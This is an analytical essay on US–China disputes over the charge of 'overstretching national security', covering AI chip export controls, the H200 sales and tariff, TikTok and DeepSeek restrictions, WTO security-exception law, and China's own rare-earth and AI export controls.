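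The list cannot show how often officials use the phrases. Searching for a phrase mostly finds statements that contain it, so 11 in 14 is certainly too high a share, and other replies must be missing. The list also cannot show whether use is growing, because there is no similar list for earlier years. It leaves out replies to other governments, too. In October 2025, for example, the MFA made the charge against Britain over its reported security concerns about a £1.5 billion investment by a Chinese wind turbine company, according to Xinhua's *China warns UK against overstretching national security concept* (2025).

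### Four answers in three weeks

The November and December statements in the table show how much a spokesperson can vary the formula on a single topic. On 12 November 2026 a reporter asked Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University in China had bought several of Nvidia's H200 AI chips despite US export controls. Mao said, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned", then accused the United States of overstretching national security, drawing up discriminatory lists and suppressing Chinese institutions. That charge does not answer the question of whether a Chinese university had got round the controls.

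State media made it harder to see that Mao had made the charge without knowing the case. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) put the charge first and Mao's statement about not knowing the case in the last line. The Chinese report on Yicai, which drew on the state broadcaster, said only that a reporter had asked about US chips sold to China. It mentioned neither the university nor Mao's lack of knowledge, so the charge reads like an ordinary comment on US policy.

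The next day a foreign reporter asked about chip bills in Congress. Mao objected only to the abuse of export controls and urged both countries to keep trade relations stable, according to Legal Daily (法治日报). Four days later the MFA used both charges against the remote-access rule. It may have responded differently because the bills were only proposals while the rule was a decision, though MOFCOM had used both charges against a bill in April.

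On 3 December a reporter asked about a closed hearing in Congress with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Mao again said she did not know the details, and added only that China's position on US chip controls was "consistent" (一贯的), according to a Beijing News report on Sina. Anyone who followed the briefings would recognize the same complaint, but a count of the phrase would miss this answer.

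### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Chinese statements on AI policy go beyond the overstretching charge and complain that powerful countries are stopping others from developing. The main text is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. On the same day, MOFCOM replied to tighter US chip rules, but the initiative is probably too broad to have been a quick response to them.

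The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not name the United States, but two of its sentences closely fit US chip policy. In them, the government opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a summary from the day of the launch, includes the point about exclusive groups but omits the one about monopolies and coercion.

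Many governments would find much of the initiative uncontroversial. China calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, protecting personal data, keeping AI under human control and using it cautiously in the military. It also says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It wants developing countries to have a greater say and supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General by letter on 23 October 2023.

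This gives other countries a reason to care about the dispute. A government with no chip industry has little stake in what happens to Huawei, but it may well want equal rights to AI.

Neither the initiative nor any of the 14 statements, as state media reported them, describes AI as a race. Most of that language has come from Americans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

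The ministries also have a reason to avoid the word. If AI were a race for world power, restricting a rival's access to chips would be much easier to defend as a security measure.

### Arguments about an arms race

Some Americans defend the controls because they believe there is a race. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind such views. On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing until it could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive, and so could a chip rule that delays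 a competitor by that long.

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner added the safety argument that a country comfortably ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, and can then negotiate safety rules with China from a position of strength.

The evidence for all this is mostly forecasts. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI coding tools may be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development, but they doubt the rest of Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States pulled ahead, and that the US government would use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. Amadori and colleagues point out that the plan also assumes people could control such powerful systems at all.

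Amodei and Aschenbrenner treat a lead in general AI capability as a security interest in itself, which Chinese officials would call a clear example of overstretching. This is the two sides' deepest disagreement about the term. Who is right depends largely on whether a lead in AI can become lasting military dominance, which nobody has yet seen happen.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, but fear that it may feel forced to try if Americans keep insisting that it already is. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also see less secrecy around AI than in the nuclear arms race.

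That is decent evidence about who talks of a race, but weaker evidence about what China is doing, since a government can compete without announcing it. Amadori and colleagues list the Chinese company Alibaba among those explicitly aiming for superintelligence, though that is the company's goal and not necessarily the government's.

There is even less evidence that the export controls themselves push China to race. Rendall and colleagues cite the loosening of US controls, including permission to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that Washington is not racing consistently. Gao and Bu offer some indirect support for the claim, because they respond to American restrictions by urging China to gain more control over critical technologies, but a country can want its own chips without wanting to be first to superintelligence.

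Other scholars see China's language as part of a bid for influence. Lim and colleagues write that China now promotes its views on the global order and is increasingly confident about shaping debates on global governance. They do not discuss the AI initiative, but Chinese officials have been fairly open about its purpose. The MFA said the initiative "drew up blueprints" for international discussions and rule-making. In November 2023 Gao Lin, an official at China's internet regulator, proposed using it as a framework for technical standards and promoting it "across various platforms and occasions", according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Gao and Bu likewise want China, as a voice for developing countries, to promote "institutional checks on the overstretch of security".

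China can want to write the rules and still be sincere in its complaint about being shut out of a market. The initiative is also much stronger evidence of a bid for leadership than the daily replies are. Lim and colleagues found that the MFA's harsher language from 2020 to 2022 was mainly condemnation and did little to promote any particular policy. Likewise, in most of their replies on chips, the ministries tell Washington to stop but rarely say what rules they would accept.

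## Whether the charge is true of the United States, and of China

One reasonable way to judge the ministries' charge is to ask whether a government has a real security interest, whether its measure fits that interest, and whether the measure is lawful. A government with a real interest may still write a rule that reaches much too far, and even a rule that fits the interest may break trade law.

### The military case for the chip controls

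US officials give their reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the main text of the December 2024 rules. They argue that advanced chips give China the computing power for AI systems that could modernize its armed forces, improve the design and testing of weapons, and help it watch its own population. Under its strategy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, so a civilian company's chips may end up helping the army. China could also make such chips itself, so BIS controls the machines used to make them. It restricts high-bandwidth memory partly because advanced AI might support cyberattacks or help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

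That is a real security interest by any ordinary standard, but the case for the controls is weaker because the danger is so indirect. BIS restricts machines that make chips that run models an army might use, and those machines and chips also have many civilian customers. BIS's explanation includes no estimate of how much of China's advanced computing serves the military.

McGuire (2025) defended broad controls before a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had worked on export controls in government. McGuire called chipmaking tools the "single most decisive leverage point" against China, because nobody can make advanced chips without American or allied tools and China finds them very hard to copy. McGuire wanted country-wide restrictions on every tool capable of advanced production, arguing that lists of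 named companies can't keep up with China's new factories and complicated ownership.

The best answer to the charge of overstretching is probably that a narrow rule doesn't protect anything if buyers can easily get round it. But McGuire also wanted to stop China from dominating the manufacture of mature-node chips, the older designs found in cars and household appliances, and complained that American firms were losing market share because of gaps in allied controls. Those aims are much closer to what MOFCOM alleges.

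### How far the controls have widened

A year after its first chip controls of October 2022, BIS adjusted the technical limits and extended the controls to many other countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through them. The December 2024 rules followed, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration never enforced it and rescinded most of it in November 2026, but in the same document added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022. They think the purpose is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for leading AI models, military and civilian.

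The widening of US controls does not by itself prove abuse, because some of it responded to evasion. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 rules, found that the average price of lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) imported into China rose by more than 200 percent after early 2022, while the global average price of comparable machines from the Dutch maker ASML rose by about 20 percent over two years. Rhodium concluded that Chinese factories were buying more advanced models while they still could. Some companies also built officially low-end factories next to advanced ones and linked them with a "wafer bridge", so that equipment bought for one could serve the other.

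The stated aim of the 2024 rules is more awkward for Washington. BIS wrote that it wanted to "impair" China's capability to produce advanced chips, and complained that China's drive for self-sufficiency harms the "technology leadership" of the United States and its allies. BIS in effect answers the charge of abuse by saying that it cannot prevent military use without holding back China's chip industry. That answer is coherent, but the remark about leadership shows that military risk was not the only motive.

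BIS also said it had designed the controls to avoid significant harm to commercial supply chains. Rhodium describes features that support this, including an exception for equipment used to make older chips. But the new Entity List additions covered most of China's prominent toolmakers, even though the leading ones were well behind the best foreign companies. Rhodium also found that US controls had so far sped up China's campaign to build its own chip industry, while McGuire thinks they have slowed its progress in advanced chips. Both may be right, since a shortage can hold back current production while attracting investment in future production.

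### The H20 and H200 sales

The US government weakened its own case when it began letting Nvidia sell restricted AI chips to China for a payment. The first was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but by August it had agreed to license that chip and a comparable one from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, and sales soon dwindled.

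For the more powerful H200, the United States uses a tariff instead of a share of revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The tariff that followed applies to certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. The day after Trump ordered the tariff, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption that it would refuse H200 licences for China with case-by-case review. The new conditions, set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, so the testing requirement means they have to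 pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government can collect the tariff when they enter.

The tariff rests on Section 232, the national security law behind the 2018 steel tariffs. The Trump administration therefore used a security power to raise money from chips that it had just decided China could buy. This fits the word "overstretching" better than anything else in the US record on chips.

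Some of the other conditions do address security, by requiring buyers to screen their customers and keeping the ban on sales to military users. Others protect American customers by barring exports that delay US orders and capping shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Kessler also pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

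According to House committee figures reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026), by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. These approvals are hard to reconcile with any argument by BIS that military-civil fusion makes civilian buyers dangerous.

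Far fewer chips have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Beijing has restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, so the Chinese government was holding up at least those chips.

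The sales can also be read more generously. If the aim is to keep a lead in AI, the limit should rise as technology improves, and a chip too powerful to sell in 2023 may be safe to sell in 2026. Kessler said much the same, and the newest Nvidia chips remain off limits. But this defence justifies the controls by the value of staying ahead rather than the danger of particular military uses, and Chinese officials refuse to count staying ahead as a security interest.

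The remote-access rule of November 2026 raises the same problem. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they may not buy at home. That is a sensible way to protect an existing control. But the rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s can supply, and BIS had already approved nearly 200 times that many H200s for Tencent alone. The rule is easier to justify for newer chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally import.

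### TikTok and DeepSeek

In *TikTok v. Garland*, on 17 January 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government had argued that China could use the app to collect sensitive information on about 170 million Americans and could secretly influence what they watched. The Court relied only on the data-collection argument. Chinese law can oblige companies to give data to the state, and the justices accepted the risk as a reasonable inference without requiring proof that China had obtained the data.

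TikTok also argued that other apps collect similar data. The justices replied that Congress didn't have to address every such risk at once, and that a forced sale fitted the problem because it would remove Chinese control and let the app continue. They were deciding whether the law violated free speech, not whether it was fair trade, and they deferred heavily to Congress on security. Still, the ruling gives this law better support than most of the US measures have. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, so the government was evidently willing to accept the danger for the year before a deal in January 2026 gave American and other investors control of the US business.

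Regulators outside the United States have raised similar objections to DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the company from processing Italians' data, after finding DeepSeek's answers about what it collected completely insufficient. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads the following month. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to a Chinese company without consent, and it allowed downloads again once DeepSeek had made changes. These findings make it harder to dismiss the concern as an American invention. South Korea's response also shows that regulators have a milder remedy than a ban.

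The US order of October 2026 covers only federal civilian agencies, and a government has wide freedom to choose its own software. The order is least convincing where it extends to other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. A copy of a DeepSeek model running on an American server need not send anything to China, so the worry about Chinese servers cannot justify that part of the order. A different worry might, such as hidden weaknesses in the model itself.

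### What trade law allows

The GATT, the main World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods, generally forbids members to restrict exports by quota or licence, or to treat one member worse than another. The chip controls appear to do both, so their legality depends on the security exception in Article XXI. It allows a government to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", so long as the action falls into one of three categories:

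- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The government takes it during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as covering the whole provision. On that view, each government judges for itself whether the exception applies, and a WTO panel has nothing to review once a government invokes it. The position is old. In 1949 the GATT's members rejected, by 17 votes to 1, Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licensing.

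A WTO panel disagreed with the US view in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. The panel held that a government may decide what is necessary, but a panel decides objectively whether the action belongs to one of the three categories. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not emergencies. The government must also state its security interests in good faith, and its measure must have at least a plausible connection to them. Russia won because the panel found that its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency.

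The United States lost on much the same reasoning on 9 December 2022, when panels ruled on its steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The panels agreed with China's 2018 complaint, finding no emergency in international relations that could justify the tariffs. Later that month another panel rejected the security defence for a US rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The United States appealed all these rulings in January 2023. They have no binding force, because the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, as Washington blocks new appointments.

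China filed its WTO complaint about the chip controls, DS615, three days after the steel rulings. According to the U.S. Trade Representative, the complaint challenged restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking tools and related services. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China repeated its familiar accusation there, that Washington was "over-generalizing" the concept of national security. Adam Hodge, a US trade spokesman, answered that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for security questions, as quoted in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*.

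No WTO panel has ruled on the chip controls. Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* noted at the time that the request for consultations was only the first step in a long procedure, and the case has not visibly moved beyond it. China could have asked for a panel after 60 days. It may have seen little point in winning a ruling that Washington could keep from taking effect by appealing, or it may not have wanted a precedent that others could use against its own controls.

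If a panel ever ruled, the United States would have a better argument than it had on steel. The second category covers goods that supply a military establishment "indirectly", as advanced chips can, and BIS's account of military-civil fusion would give the panel a plausible connection to examine. Restrictions on purely civilian buyers would be harder to defend. None of this is settled, because panels decided the transit and steel cases under the emergency category.

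### China's own doctrine and controls

China's official concept of national security is broader than anything in the BIS rules. When Xi Jinping announced the holistic doctrine (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, he named eleven fields, including the economy, culture, technology and natural resources as well as territory and the military. Officials have since added others, including AI. The National Security Law of 2015 includes sustainable economic and social development in its definition. The 2019 Chinese commentary that accused Washington of ignoring the "boundaries" of national security used almost the same definition as the law.

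China's Export Control Law of 2020 also requires officials to follow the doctrine, and a government white paper, *China's Export Controls* (2021), adopts it while condemning the abuse of export controls. The doctrine makes it hard for China to call another country's restrictions overstretched, because if a country's economic development is part of its national security, then protecting a lead in chips is a security measure too.

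China's rare-earth rules show how the doctrine works in practice. Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets, which go into missiles and fighter jets but also into ordinary cars. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them to any country. The military interest was real, but the effects were largely civilian, and some car factories outside China soon stopped production for lack of magnets. On 9 October, MOFCOM announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This is the long-arm jurisdiction that Chinese officials condemn. Rhodium had noticed China copying such American methods as early as December 2024. The truce suspended the October rules but left the April licensing in place.

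Beijing defended the rules as lawful and limited. On 12 October 2025 MOFCOM said that they were not export bans, that it would approve applications that met the requirements, and that China controlled only about 900 items while the US list had more than 3,000. The defence is partly fair, because a licence requirement is less severe than a ban, and China published its rules and suspended some of them.

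Each part has a weakness, though. The number of items is a poor measure of their importance when one country refines most of the world's supply. A licence protects civilian buyers only if officials grant it in time, and the mineral ban of December 2024 had no licensing system for American buyers. Compliance with Chinese law does not set China's rules apart, because the US controls comply with American law. China also lost a WTO case in 2014 over earlier rare-earth quotas and duties, although it had defended those on grounds of conservation, not security.

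China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 extend the same approach to AI. They would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to *China implements restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or with certain world-leading abilities, could need permission. MOFCOM called the measures "necessary" and said they would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

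The bans on defence agents and on models trained with sensitive data fit a security purpose well. A limit based on size or world-leading ability fits less closely. Like the American limits on chip performance, it restricts a technology because it is powerful, whoever the customer is. The solar controls are even harder to explain as a security measure, although MOFCOM named security as only one of its reasons. However, the draft is still a proposal, and it would not cover access through websites and apps or technology already public through open-source releases, as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported.

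### Why hypocrisy does not settle the matter

China's conduct does not make its charge false. Its own export controls have no bearing on whether the H200 tariff serves American security. China won the steel rulings, for example, while running a broad security doctrine of its own.

China's conduct does count against the standard its officials use. MOFCOM defends its own controls by saying they have a legal basis, allow licences and leave civilian trade open. BIS could say the same of the chip controls and point to almost 880,000 approved chips. If that defence is good enough for rare earths, MOFCOM needs a further reason to call the American controls abusive. Otherwise, the charge also applies to some of China's controls.
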